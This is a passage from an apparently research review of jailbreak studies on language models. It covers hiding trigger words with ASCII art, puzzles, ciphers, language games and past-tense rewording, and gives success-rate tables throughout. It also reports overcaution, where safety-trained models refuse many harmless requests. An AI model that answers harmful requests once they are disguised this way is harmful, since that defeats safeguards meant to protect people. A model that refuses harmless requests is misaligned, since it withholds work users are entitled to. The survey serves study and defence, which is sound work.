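Other methods leave the sentence in plain English and hide the word that gives it away. *ArtPrompt* does this with ASCII art, in which keyboard characters form a picture. The word "HI" might look like this:

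```
#   #  ###
#####   #
#   #  ###
```

A person can recognize letters drawn with hash signs at once, but a language model receives a sequence of tokens for hash signs, spaces and line breaks, and has to infer the shapes from their arrangement. According to *Art Attack*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the researchers replaced individual words with drawings of them, skipping words like "a" and "the". The model had to identify the drawn word, put it back in the sentence and answer.

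*ArtPrompt* (2024) reports that five leading models were poor at recognising words drawn in ASCII art, and concludes that this weakness makes them vulnerable. This is puzzling, because a model that can't identify the drawn word shouldn't be able to give an on-topic answer. Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025) raise this objection in *The TIP of the Iceberg*. They point out that *ArtPrompt*'s prompts guided the model through the decoding in detail, and argue that any small decoding task would work as well as a drawing.

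To test this, they hid key words with ten other methods, including Morse code, riddles and short Python programs. On JailbreakBench, the original ASCII-art method succeeded 29% of the time on GPT-4o. Spelling the word in the phonetic alphabet ("Bravo" for B) succeeded 61% of the time, and having the model work it out from Python code succeeded 86% of the time. The prompts differed in more than the encoding, so the figures aren't a fair ranking of the encodings, but they show that ASCII art isn't essential. A model might also guess the hidden word from the rest of the sentence. Berezin and colleagues suggest checking this by replacing the encoded word with random strings.

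They also varied the difficulty of the decoding. The hardest prompts gave no hints, the middle ones gave some guidance, and the easiest explained the solution and stated the hidden word. For one request about counterfeit money, averaged over the ten methods, the success rates were:

| Difficulty | GPT-4o | Mistral-Nemo |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 9% | 33% |
| Medium | 11% | 65% |
| Easy | 0% | 79% |

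Mistral-Nemo, a smaller model, did better the more help it had, but GPT-4o gave no harmful answers once the word that revealed the harmful request appeared openly in the prompt. The most effective amount of disguise therefore depended on the model, much as in Li and colleagues' experiments with layers.

*WordGame* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) also hides the key word, using a guessing game that replaces it with hints about its spelling, sound or use. For "bread", the hints might be that it has five letters, rhymes with "red" and goes in a toaster. The model has to guess the word, and the prompt tells it to discuss each hint before dealing with the request. A second version adds unrelated questions about subjects such as history and science, so that the reply opens with a lot of innocent text.

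Zhang and colleagues derive this design from the way developers train models on pairs of replies. In a common method, direct preference optimization, each training example consists of a request $x$, a preferred reply $y_w$ (here, a refusal) and a worse reply $y_l$ (a harmful answer). Training reduces the average of

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

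Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a reply, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability before this training. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ limits how far the model moves from its starting point. The expression shrinks as the refusal becomes more probable relative to the harmful answer.

The formula compares only the two replies in each example, and only for the requests in the training data. From this, Zhang and colleagues infer two weaknesses: a request without the word that reveals it as harmful no longer resembles the training requests, and a reply that must begin by solving a puzzle resembles neither the refusals nor the harmful answers. But models generalise beyond their training examples, so the formula can't establish that either weakness exists.

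The team tested the ingredients by adding them one after another, on a tenth of AdvBench and with repeated attempts allowed:

| Prompt | GPT-4 | Claude 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0% | 0% |
| Key word replaced by a puzzle | 68% | 38% |
| Model must also discuss the hints first | 80% | 46% |
| Unrelated questions added | 78% | 76% |

Hiding one word was enough to get past many refusals. Delaying the answer made the attack work more often, which fits the idea that the opening of a reply influences the rest. The unrelated questions made a large difference on Claude 3 but almost no difference on GPT-4. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was already easy to jailbreak without them, and that the added complexity only made its replies worse.

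### Traditional and invented language games

Speakers have long used language games to keep outsiders from following a conversation. Peng, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Playing Language Game with LLMs Leads to Jailbreaking*, tried four traditional games and eight custom ones on 300 harmful questions, 50 from each of the six domains in a test set called SALAD-Bench. They count leetspeak as a traditional game, although people write it and don't speak it. GPT-4o-mini sorted the replies. In this table of their results, the replies missing from each pair of percentages were unclear:

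| Rule | "bread" | GPT-4o: harmful answer | GPT-4o: refused | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: harmful answer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubbi Dubbi | brubead | 91% | 1% | 75% | 20% |
| Leetspeak | br34d | 93% | 0% | 20% | 77% |
| Aigy Paigy ("aig" before vowel sounds) | braigead | 93% | 1% | 83% | 11% |
| Alfa Balfa ("alf" before the first vowel) | bralfead | 85% | 2% | 63% | 32% |
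| Put "-a-" between letters | b-a-r-a-e-a-a-a-d | 87% | 1% | 65% | 25% |
| Put "-1-" before odd-numbered letters | -1-br-1-ea-1-d | 47% | 32% | 17% | 78% |
| Put "-2-" before even-numbered letters | b-2-re-2-ad | 46% | 29% | 21% | 72% |
| Reverse all but the first and last letters | baerd | 73% | 18% | 78% | 17% |
| Move the last letter to the front | dbrea | 80% | 12% | 66% | 29% |
| Move the first letter to the end | readb | 77% | 14% | 81% | 14% |
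| Change each vowel to the next one | bried | 83% | 6% | 83% | 8% |
| Use similar-looking symbols | brϵa∂ | 92% | 0% | 10% | 85% |

GPT-4o hardly ever refused a request in a traditional game. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most requests in four of the twelve games, and all four put digits or symbols inside words. One of the four was leetspeak, which is common online, and training on it might have carried over to the other three. That would be some evidence against the idea that models learn to refuse one format at a time. But Sonnet may have refused because of the strange characters, and it accepted most requests with "-a-" between the letters.

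The games don't fully account for these rates, because the prompts also told the model to answer directly, to stay in the game without translating into standard English, and not to refuse. Such instructions exploit competing objectives, so the experiment combines both weaknesses that Wei and colleagues described. In their 2023 tests, leetspeak by itself rarely worked, though the models were different. A control with the same instructions in plain English, like the one in *Logic Jailbreak*, would show how much the game itself contributes.

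Much of the same team repeated the work on a larger scale in *When Safety Alignment Fails to Generalize* (Long, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which used all of SALAD-Bench and AdvBench and had people judge the replies. The paper appeared in July 2026 but tested models from 2024, so its rates are not a guide to current systems. On SALAD-Bench, nearly all the figures for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are within about five points of the earlier ones, which is some reassurance about the earlier automatic judge. The exception is Claude 3.5 Sonnet on leetspeak, where the rate rises from 20% to 76%. The paper gives the same leetspeak rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini, 76% on SALAD-Bench and 72% on AdvBench, so a copying error seems likely.

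The choice of test set affected the results more than the choice of judge did. When the rule reversed the inner letters of each word, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 80% of requests from SALAD-Bench and 10% from AdvBench. When the rule put "-1-" before odd-numbered letters, the rates were 22% on SALAD-Bench and 84% on AdvBench. Neither rule was more effective on both sets, so a success rate on one set of requests may be a poor guide to the rate on another.

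### Why readable games differ from ciphers

Peng and colleagues give two reasons for preferring language games to encodings such as Base64. One is that a mistake in the model's reply does less damage. "Bread" in Base64 is "YnJlYWQ=". If the model leaves out the second character, the rest are grouped incorrectly, and a decoder returns a backtick, an unprintable byte and the letters "XY". If the model leaves a letter out of "brubead", a person can still guess the word from the remaining letters and the rest of the sentence.

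The contrast is weaker for other ciphers. One wrong letter in a Caesar shift spoils one letter of the message, and even in Base64, substituting one character damages at most two letters. The games differ in that people can read them without a decoder and repair small errors as they go. This matters because the models made many errors. Peng and colleagues say that replies in the games were typically full of hallucinations (false or invented content). Readers can't repair those so easily.

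Their other reason is that, as with sequences of ciphers, there are too many possible games for developers to cover one by one. A user can change the syllable in Ubbi Dubbi to any other string. Strings of one to three letters alone give

$$26 + 26^2 + 26^3 = 18{,}278$$

versions of that one rule, before anyone adds digits, moves letters or combines rules. Software can also do the inventing: when Long and colleagues had GPT-4o propose and revise rules, it found one with a success rate of at least 90% on AdvBench for eight of the nine models they tested. They also found that fine-tuning a model to refuse requests in one game gave it little protection against the others.

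## The view that refusal is learned for particular text formats

A developer who finds that a model answers harmful requests in Ubbi Dubbi can add refusals in Ubbi Dubbi to its training. If the model has a general rule against helping with such requests but didn't apply it to Ubbi Dubbi, the new examples might lead it to refuse in other language games too. If it has learned to refuse such requests only in certain text formats, it will stop answering them in Ubbi Dubbi but keep answering them in Pig Latin.

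### The case for the view

Wei and colleagues hypothesize that a model answers harmful requests in Base64 because it "has never been trained to refuse such prompts", a failure they call mismatched generalization. Long and colleagues similarly suggest, based on language games, that "current alignment mechanisms may encode refusal behaviors in a format-specific manner".

The argument does not explain why answering spreads to new formats when refusing does not. Like safety training, instruction tuning leaves out most formats, yet models follow instructions in them. The amount of data may be part of the reason, since ordinary prompts can far outnumber safety prompts in instruction tuning. Answering also fits better with pretraining, in which questions are usually followed by answers and seldom by refusals.

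The best evidence for the view comes from experiments that measure understanding and refusal in the same text format. Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, taught models a simple letter-substitution cipher, then tested them on ordinary exam questions and harmful requests from AdvBench, both in plain English and in the cipher. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini at first got no exam questions right in the cipher. After fine-tuning, it had clearly learned to read it, answering 90% of science questions correctly in the cipher and 89% in English, and 88% of mathematics problems in the cipher and 83% in English. Its refusals mostly did not carry over, and its rate of harmful answers was 74.3% in the cipher, compared with 13.3% in English.

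Some of the fine-tuning data was harmful material in the cipher, which makes the rise less surprising, but the team reports that harmless data alone can also produce the effect. Two other models learned the cipher only from examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning. Harmful answers rose from 2.3% to 43.0% on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and from 0% to 12.0% on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. Claude did nearly as well on science and mathematics in the cipher as in English, so it could decode the cipher, and most of its refusals must have carried over to it.

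Wei and colleagues also found signs that developers can train a model against one kind of jailbreak and leave it vulnerable to others. They tried four popular role-play prompts on 32 harmful requests. Three of the prompts got harmful answers from GPT-4 on at least half of the requests. None of the four got them from Claude v1.3 on more than 9%, and Anthropic seems to have trained that model against harmful role play. Claude also refused a harmless request when it came inside these prompts, as if it had learned to refuse the role play itself. But for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the other methods worked on Claude.

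### Training a model to refuse in one game

Long and colleagues tested the view by training models to refuse harmful requests written in the eight games they invented. They trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, on each game. Each training set had 300 harmful requests from SALAD-Bench, written in that game and paired with refusals. It also had 810 general-knowledge questions with ordinary answers, in the same game, so that the model wouldn't learn to refuse everything written that way.

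The team trained the copies with LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, a cheap form of fine-tuning. A language model stores most of its parameters in large grids of numbers called matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in a matrix $W$. LoRA leaves $W$ as it is and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, $B$ and $A$:

$$W' = W + s\,BA$$

Training changes only $B$ and $A$, while $s$ is a fixed scaling factor. Some matrices in Llama-3.1-70B have 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 67 million numbers. Long and colleagues used a rank of 16, so $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows. For a matrix of that size, $B$ and $A$ together contain 262,144 numbers, about 0.4% as many as $W$. LoRA therefore allows a much narrower range of changes than ordinary fine-tuning.

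After three passes through the data, each copy gave harmful answers to between 1% and 8% of requests in the game it had trained on. In the other seven games, the rates ranged from 23% to 75%.

The team then trained a copy on seven games at once, but not on the game that puts "-a-" between letters. The copy gave harmful answers to between 2% and 7% of requests in the seven games, and to 76% in the game left out of training.

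For the last test, Long and colleagues used the copy trained only on the "-a-" game and changed the inserted string. With "@p@" in place of "-a-", "bread" becomes "b@p@r@p@e@p@a@p@d". The rule is the same, but the success rate rose from 2% to 98%. With three other strings, it was 75%, 90% and 94%. They conclude that the model had learned to recognise narrow surface patterns.

### Comparison with the untrained model

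A rate of 50% in an unfamiliar game looks like a failure of transfer, but it depends on where the model started. Long and colleagues also measured Llama-3.1-70B before any of this training. The table sets those rates, from SALAD-Bench, beside the later ones:

| Game | Before added training | After training on this game | After training on one other game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put "-a-" between letters | 91% | 2% | 42–51% |
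| Put "-1-" before odd-numbered letters | 66% | 2% | 26–37% |
| Put "-2-" before even-numbered letters | 80% | 4% | 28–40% |
| Reverse all but the first and last letters | 84% | 3% | 23–29% |
| Move the last letter to the front | 74% | 6% | 41–51% |
| Move the first letter to the end | 51% | 8% | 47–53% |
| Change each vowel to the next one | 55% | 2% | 65–72% |
| Use similar-looking symbols | 25% | 1% | 68–75% |

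Training on a different game lowered the rate of harmful answers from 66% to 47%, averaged over all eight games. In five of the games, the average drop was between 27 and 58 percentage points. For example, copies of the model trained without any refusals in the game that reverses inner letters gave harmful answers to about 26% of requests in that game, compared with 84% before training. If refusals applied only to the format used in training, these rates should hardly have changed.

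The results were different in the other three games. The rate of harmful answers barely changed when the rule moved the first letter to the end, rose by about 14 points when the rule changed the vowels, and rose from 25% to about 72% in the symbol game. Adding refusals in one game therefore affected other games, but unevenly, and it sometimes made harmful answers more likely.

The 810 ordinary answers may explain the rise, because they gave the model practice at answering questions in strange spellings. This practice may have made it better at reading the symbols or more likely to answer. The untrained model's low rate doesn't show that it was refusing, because the judges counted both refusals and irrelevant replies as failures. Training another copy on the ordinary answers alone would have separated the effect of the practice from the effect of the refusals.

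Which game a copy had trained on also made little difference. The rates in the last column vary by no more than 12 points within any row. Training on "-1-" gave some extra protection against "-2-", where the rate was 28% compared with an average of 36% after training on the other games. But for the two games that move a letter from one end of a word to the other, training on one gave almost no extra protection against the second. Most of the change seems to come from something all eight training sets had in common, perhaps refusals of harmful requests written in an odd spelling of any kind.

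If so, the result for the changed strings is hard to understand. The copy trained on "-a-" gave harmful answers to 98% of requests with "@p@" but only 23% with the inner letters reversed, a much less similar game. It is also unclear why training on seven games should leave the "-a-" game at 76% when training on any one of them brought it down to between 42% and 51%. A model learning a general lesson should have learned it better from seven games than from one. Long and colleagues don't report the untrained model's rates for the changed strings or any repeat runs, so these differences could have several causes.

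The two columns of after-training rates may not be strictly comparable with the starting rates. Long and colleagues say that they used the full test sets and human judges, but their rates for the changed strings and for games outside the training data are identical to those Peng and colleagues published in 2024, using fewer questions and an automatic judge. Only the rates for the trained game differ, at 0% to 3% in the earlier paper. The two papers therefore mostly report one experiment, and the second isn't an independent replication. The same changes of questions and judge made little difference to most of the rates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they probably don't explain a fall of 58 points or a rise of 47.

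Some of the test questions may also have been in the training data. The 300 training requests and the 300 test questions used in 2024 both came from the same six SALAD-Bench categories, 50 from each, and neither paper describes a separate set of requests for testing. If the two sets were the same, the low rates in the trained game could partly reflect memorised questions. The failures elsewhere would then be more striking, because the model would have answered requests it had just learned to refuse once they were spelled differently.

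A model can also reach a low rate of harmful answers by refusing everything in a certain format. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that tests of encoded requests usually lack harmless requests in the same encoding. Long and colleagues included ordinary answers in training to prevent blanket refusals, but they don't report how often the trained copies refused harmless questions. Without that figure, the fall to between 1% and 8% doesn't show that a copy learned to recognise harm, even in the game it was trained on.

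### A change of tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion did measure wrongful refusals in a similar experiment with a much simpler change of wording. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024), they put harmful requests into the past tense, the way "How do people bake bread?" becomes "How did people bake bread?" GPT-4o's rate of harmful answers on JailbreakBench rose from 1% to 57% with one attempt, and to 88% when the attacker could try 20 rewordings.

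They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, each paired with a refusal, along with varying amounts of ordinary conversation. They kept another 50 requests for testing. To check for wrongful refusals, they used 100 harmless requests on sensitive topics:

| Refusals as a share of the training data | Harmful answers, past tense | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
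| No added training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

Since the test requests were new, the model had learned more than the training questions themselves. It had learned something about harmful requests in the past tense, or about refusing in general. The last column suggests that much of what it learned was to refuse more in general. A modest number of examples can close one known gap, but the model may also refuse more harmless requests as a result.

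Putting a request in the past tense can change its meaning as well as its format, because a question about what people once did can be a question about history. Requests in the future tense worked less well than those in the past tense, with a success rate of 61% on GPT-4o after 20 attempts. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that models may treat questions about the past as more innocent, or that safety data may contain more requests about the future.

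They also note that refusal training tends to carry over to other languages. Translation changes nearly every word of a request, while a change of tense alters only a few. If only distance from the safety examples mattered, translation should have been the more effective disguise. To predict such results, a version of the format view would need a measure of which differences between texts affect the model's refusals, and neither Wei and colleagues nor Long and colleagues offer one.

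### Lists, poems and matching refusals

Instruction tuning can also create a weakness in a particular format. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025; presented at ICLR 2026) studied requests that ask for a certain style of answer, such as a list or a poem. They took 2,134 harmful requests from seven test sets and cut each one down to its subject, so that a request like "create a list of healthy snacks" would become "healthy snacks". Of 36 models, 32 gave more harmful answers to the full requests than to the shortened ones.

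That comparison is a little unfair, because a bare phrase contains no specific request and a model can reasonably reply with a general remark. In a smaller test, the team added six styles to each of 50 harmful subjects. The average rate of harmful answers across the models rose by 1.5 points for lists and by 28.7 points for Shakespearean English.

In the more informative experiment, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 harmless instructions in one style, then gave them harmful requests in several styles. The rate of harmful answers rose in every style, most sharply in the one used for training. For example, a copy trained to write lists became especially likely to comply with harmful requests for lists.

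The added training contained nothing harmful, so the model must have learned the tendency from harmless examples. Xiao and colleagues suggest that it learned to associate the style with innocent requests. This may help explain why models generalize answering more widely than refusing. If the instruction data has thousands of harmless requests for lists and the safety data has few harmful ones, the model learns to treat a request for a list as a sign that it should answer.

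The model had learned to respond to the kind of answer requested, which is a broader pattern than exact wording or a fixed string like "-a-". Harmful answers also rose when a request asked for a list in different words from those used in training. They rose much less when a request shared only the opening word "create" with the training examples and didn't ask for a list.

Their remedy, SafeStyle, adds 50 refusals in the same style as the fine-tuning data. The table gives the change in the attack success rate after Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on 10,000 harmless instructions in each style, measured in percentage points on harmful requests in that style:

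| Style | No added refusals | Refusals in mixed styles | SafeStyle |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| News story | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Shakespearean English | +13.2 | −6.9 | −34.0 |
| Code function | +36.0 | −1.7 | −8.4 |

Refusals in the matching style always worked best, as the format view predicts. But refusals in mixed styles prevented more than half of the increase in every case, and sometimes all of it. For lists, the two differed by less than half a point. These requests remain in readable English, so refusals may carry over more easily than between invented spellings.

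SafeStyle suits a company adapting a model for a known purpose, such as drafting legal documents. It needs only a few examples, and in this experiment it reduced answer quality only slightly. It helps less against an attacker who can invent a format, because the developer has to know which style to match.

Training on particular disguises also gives partial protection in other kinds of model. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports experiments on OLMoE, a model that sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. OLMoE was trained against one of three jailbreak methods at a time and tested on new harmful requests. Training against one method, Flip, raised the model's safety score on Flip from 0.22 to 1.00 but barely changed its scores on the other two. Training against another, Pers, raised the score on Flip to 0.55 and on the third method from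 0.25 to 0.54. Training against one disguise can evidently help with others, but the benefit may be mostly one-way.

Sometimes the added training does harm. In *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026), a model trained to refuse three kinds of unfinished prompt became more vulnerable to most of the other kinds. As with the symbol game, a developer who tested only the formats used in training would have missed this.

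### From added training to a developer's own

Long and colleagues further trained a model that Meta had already safety-trained, so their experiment shows the effect of adding a small batch of refusals in one strange spelling. It can't show how the model originally learned to refuse, because Meta's training differed from theirs in several ways that could affect how far refusals carry over.

Long and colleagues used 300 refusals per game, while the safety data for Olmo 3 included more than 100,000 prompts. Their data was also less varied. When every example uses the same rule, a model can do well by learning a shortcut that works only for that rule, and mixed requests in ordinary language make such shortcuts less useful. Developers also commonly use preference training and reinforcement learning, may adjust all of a model's parameters, and sometimes train it to reason about a safety policy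 before answering. Long and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one open model and one method, and didn't cover the full range of alignment techniques.

The behaviour of finished models gives more direct evidence about full safety training, but outsiders seldom know what the training data contained. GPT-4's refusal of most Base64 requests counts against the format view only if Wei and colleagues were right that its safety data lacked Base64. If the data did include Base64, the requests GPT-4 answered aren't good evidence of what happens when a format is missing.

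Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) argue in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* that full safety training makes refusals more likely on familiar kinds of prompt but leaves the ability to produce harmful text in place. They cite research suggesting that reinforcement learning changes how often a model uses its existing abilities and doesn't give it new ones. That research concerns reasoning, however, and they did no training to test whether the same holds for refusals.

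Shida and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on 70 prompts, ten in each of seven categories of harm. The prompts combined up to three elements: a table contrasting good and bad replies, an expert role for the model, and a demand that it rate its own confidence in a structured format. The attack success rate was 14.3% with the table alone and 71.4% with all three elements. They take this as support for mismatched generalization.

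The evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages. Shida and colleagues also report how many categories each combination succeeded in, and the rates match those counts exactly (one of seven is 14.3%, and five of seven is 71.4%). The rates may therefore rest on seven outcomes rather than 70. The table and self-rating together reached 71.4% with or without the expert role. Shida and colleagues attribute the success to several simultaneous demands overloading the model's reasoning about safety. A gap in the safety data could also explain it, and an expert role can work through competing objectives. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

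In a larger study, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave many pretrained models the same safety training. They started with 75 models of about a billion parameters, three for each of 25 mixes of pretraining data. The three models for each mix differed in their random starting values and in the order of the data. The team then trained two versions of each model with the same instruction tuning and preference training, shuffling the examples differently for each version, which produced 150 models in all.

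They then sent every model 3,212 jailbreak prompts, sampled 20 replies to each, and compared the models' non-refusal rates prompt by prompt. Two models from the same pretraining run had a correlation of 0.984, so they failed on almost exactly the same prompts. Models from different runs on the same data had a correlation of 0.811. Changing the pretraining data as well lowered the correlation only to 0.779.

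Chance differences between pretraining runs clearly affected the models' weaknesses even when their safety data was identical, so the formats in that data don't determine everything. When the team replaced the safety data used in instruction tuning with data from other public collections, the gap between related and unrelated models stayed about the same. A correlation of 0.811 is still high, partly because all the models tended to refuse the plainest harmful requests and to fail on the strongest jailbreaks.

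Chang and colleagues tested 91 jailbreak templates and found that two models from different pretraining runs had the same most effective template in only 27% of comparisons. This matters for the language games because Long and colleagues studied a single pretrained model. Another pretraining run of Llama-3.1-70B on the same data might have produced a different pattern of rises and falls. However, Chang and colleagues' models were far smaller, and their prompts mostly wrapped requests in other text instead of encoding them, which limits the comparison.

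A developer can also train directly for consistency between formats. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes a method that pairs each direct request with a jailbreak version and trains the model to refuse both in the same way. But its 100 test requests used the same kind of jailbreak as the 100 training requests, so the test shows whether the training generalizes to new requests, but not to new formats.

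A firmer test of the format view would start with a pretrained model and vary which formats appear in its full safety training. It would then present harmful and harmless requests in a format left out of that training, after checking that the model can read it. Open models make this experiment possible, and Wei and colleagues called for open replications of safety training in 2023. Even then, a model might fail to refuse either because it doesn't detect the harm in the unfamiliar text or because it detects the harm and answers anyway. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) suggests the first explanation is possible, since it found that a cipher sharply weakened a harm-detection signal inside three models.

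## The view that the model recognises harm but does not refuse

On this view, a model often recognises the harm in a disguised request and answers anyway. The disguise would then work mainly by changing the model's task, so that other instructions in the prompt outweigh its tendency to refuse, or by making it begin its reply in a way that a refusal seldom follows. The format view is instead that the model answers because nothing in the unfamiliar text triggers a refusal.

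### Competing aims in training

The best-known version of this view is competing objectives, one of Wei and colleagues' two hypotheses. They trace the conflict to what training rewards. For InstructGPT, the model on which they say GPT-4 is based, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(z)\right]$$

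Here $r(x,y)$ is the score for a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$, and a well-judged refusal can score highly. The next term penalises the model $\pi$ more the further it moves from $\pi_0$, its state before this stage. The last term rewards the model for predicting ordinary pretraining text $z$, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ weight these two terms. Both terms keep the model close to its earlier habits, which include following instructions and continuing text plausibly. Wei and colleagues conclude that more data or a larger model won't remove the trade-off, but the formula doesn't prove that jailbreaks exploit it.

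They tested the idea on requests in plain English by adding rules against apologies and common refusal phrases. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 25% of the 32 requests and Claude v1.3 to 16%, compared with 3% and 0% without the rules. When they reversed the rules to encourage apologies, neither model gave any harmful answers. The models could easily read these requests, so the rules must have suppressed refusal itself.

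### Encoding the request, the reply or both

Some of the best evidence that the same thing happens with disguised requests comes from Wei and colleagues' own Base64 experiment. Besides the full prompt, which encoded the request and asked for an encoded reply, they tried each part separately:

| Text in Base64 | GPT-4: harmful answer | GPT-4: refused | Claude v1.3: harmful answer | Claude v1.3: refused |
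|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 94% | 0% | 100% |
| Request only | 9% | 88% | 0% | 97% |
| Reply only | 6% | 94% | 3% | 94% |
| Request and reply | 34% | 66% | 38% | 56% |

Both models refused nearly all of the encoded requests when they didn't have to encode the reply. The models could evidently read the requests, since only 3% of the replies were unclear. Unfamiliar input therefore doesn't seem to be the whole cause. If it were, encoding only the request should have worked about as well as encoding both the request and the reply, because the input is equally unfamiliar either way.

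The two parts also did more together than their separate effects would suggest. If each had worked independently, the combined rate on GPT-4 would have been

$$1 - (1 - 0.09)(1 - 0.06) \approx 0.14$$

and on Claude it would have been 3%. The actual rates were 34% and 38%. With only 32 requests, GPT-4's rates rest on three, two and eleven harmful answers, and a few different replies would have narrowed the gap considerably. Claude's counts of zero, one and twelve are harder to put down to chance.

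Wei and colleagues suggest that what a model has already written in its reply affects whether it goes on to refuse, as it does when a prompt dictates a cheerful opening. A refusal in English can begin with "I'm sorry", which safety training has made very likely after a harmful request. In Base64 those words become "SSdtIHNvcnJ5", a string that safety training has probably never rewarded. A model that recognised the harm could therefore still have had little training in how to start a refusal in Base64.

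Most of this is compatible with the format view. Refusal may depend on either the request or the reply being in familiar text. An English request could trigger refusal directly. An English reply could supply the usual opening for a refusal, or lead the model to translate the request first and so expose its meaning. The exchange would fall outside the safety data only when both the request and the reply are encoded. The experiment rules out the simplest version of the format view, in which only the input matters, but not a version that also covers the reply.

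### A cipher with nothing enciphered

SelfCipher, which Yuan and colleagues tested alongside real ciphers, tells the model that it is an expert in an unspecified code and should communicate in that code. But the instructions, the unsafe examples, the request and the reply are all in ordinary language, with no unfamiliar characters.

On English requests about crime, GPT-4's unsafety rate was 70.9% when the prompt combined unsafe examples with the pretence of a code, and 1.0% with the examples alone. The 70.9% rate was similar to its rate with the Caesar cipher. In Chinese, the rates were 53.3% with the pretence and 0.5% without it. The method also raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate in English from 3.5% to 38.2%, although that model couldn't produce a single valid reply in the Caesar cipher.

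Yuan and colleagues suggest that language models have a "secret cipher" of their own, which the prompt brings out. Role play is a simpler explanation. The prompt sets up an exercise with its own rules and gives examples of harmful requests getting harmful answers, and the model continues the pattern. GPT-4 refused similar requests without the exercise, so it could recognise the harm in them.

SelfCipher shows that a prompt can produce a similar result without a real cipher. Much of a cipher's high success rate may therefore come from the instructions around it, although real ciphers may also have an effect of their own. The same may be true of Peng and colleagues' language games, because their prompts also discouraged refusal.

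### Refusing to decode a message

If refusal can depend on the decoded meaning of a text, a model should treat harmful and harmless messages differently even when both are in the same cipher. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) tested this by asking five models to decode messages without acting on them. The messages included 100 harmful requests and 78 harmless texts, ranging from news headlines to imitations of Shakespeare.

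Averaged over four easy ciphers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decoded 71% of the harmless texts exactly, but only 46% of the harmful requests. GPT-4o's rate fell much less, from 48% to 42%. Neither model could read one of the four, Bacon's cipher, which lowers all of these averages. Claude's results for the other three were:

| Cipher | Exact: harmless | Exact: harmful | Similarity: harmless | Similarity: harmful |
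|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesar shift | 99% | 64% | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Morse code | 95% | 61% | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Atbash | 90% | 58% | 0.99 | 0.92 |

The similarity score depends on how many single-character changes would turn the model's answer into the original text, with 1.00 for a perfect match. With the Caesar shift and Morse code, exact matches and similarity fell together, as they would if Claude had declined to decode about a third of the harmful requests. With Atbash, similarity stayed high, so most of the drop in exact matches probably came from small mistakes. GPT-4o's losses look like mistakes too. In Morse code, it decoded 86% of both kinds of text exactly, and its similarity scores for the Caesar shift barely changed.

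Encrypted harmful requests look no stranger than encrypted harmless ones, so Claude must have recovered some of the meaning before it refused, and the unfamiliar characters didn't prevent the refusal. However, the prompts asked the models to reason step by step, so Claude may already have written the request out in English before refusing it. Maskey and colleagues also compared decoding scores rather than counting refusals directly, and their harmless texts differed from the harmful requests in length and style.

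*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* used better-matched requests. For 100 harmful requests it took 100 harmless ones on similar themes, and presented both sets in three ways. The first was plain text. The second was a template that announced an encoding, but with the text left unchanged, much as in SelfCipher. The third used the same template and replaced letters with lookalike characters. Each cell of this table gives the refusal rate for harmful requests, then for harmless ones:

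| Model | Plain text | Template, unchanged text | Template, lookalike letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93% / 10% | 99% / 83% | 98% / 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93% / 11% | 92% / 12% | 88% / 33% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 96% / 16% | 98% / 46% | 93% / 50% |
| Mistral 7B | 37% / 1% | 60% / 12% | 91% / 64% |

All four models could read the lookalike letters. Qwen still refused far more of the harmful requests than the harmless ones, so its refusals depended largely on meaning. Llama refused nearly everything, and the template alone caused most of the increase in its refusals. With Unicode mathematical bold letters, Llama distinguished somewhat between the two sets, refusing 59% of the harmful requests and 41% of the harmless ones.

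Mentioning codes in a prompt can make a model refuse either more or less often. SelfCipher made GPT-4 refuse less often, perhaps because it also included unsafe examples.

### How researchers find a refusal direction

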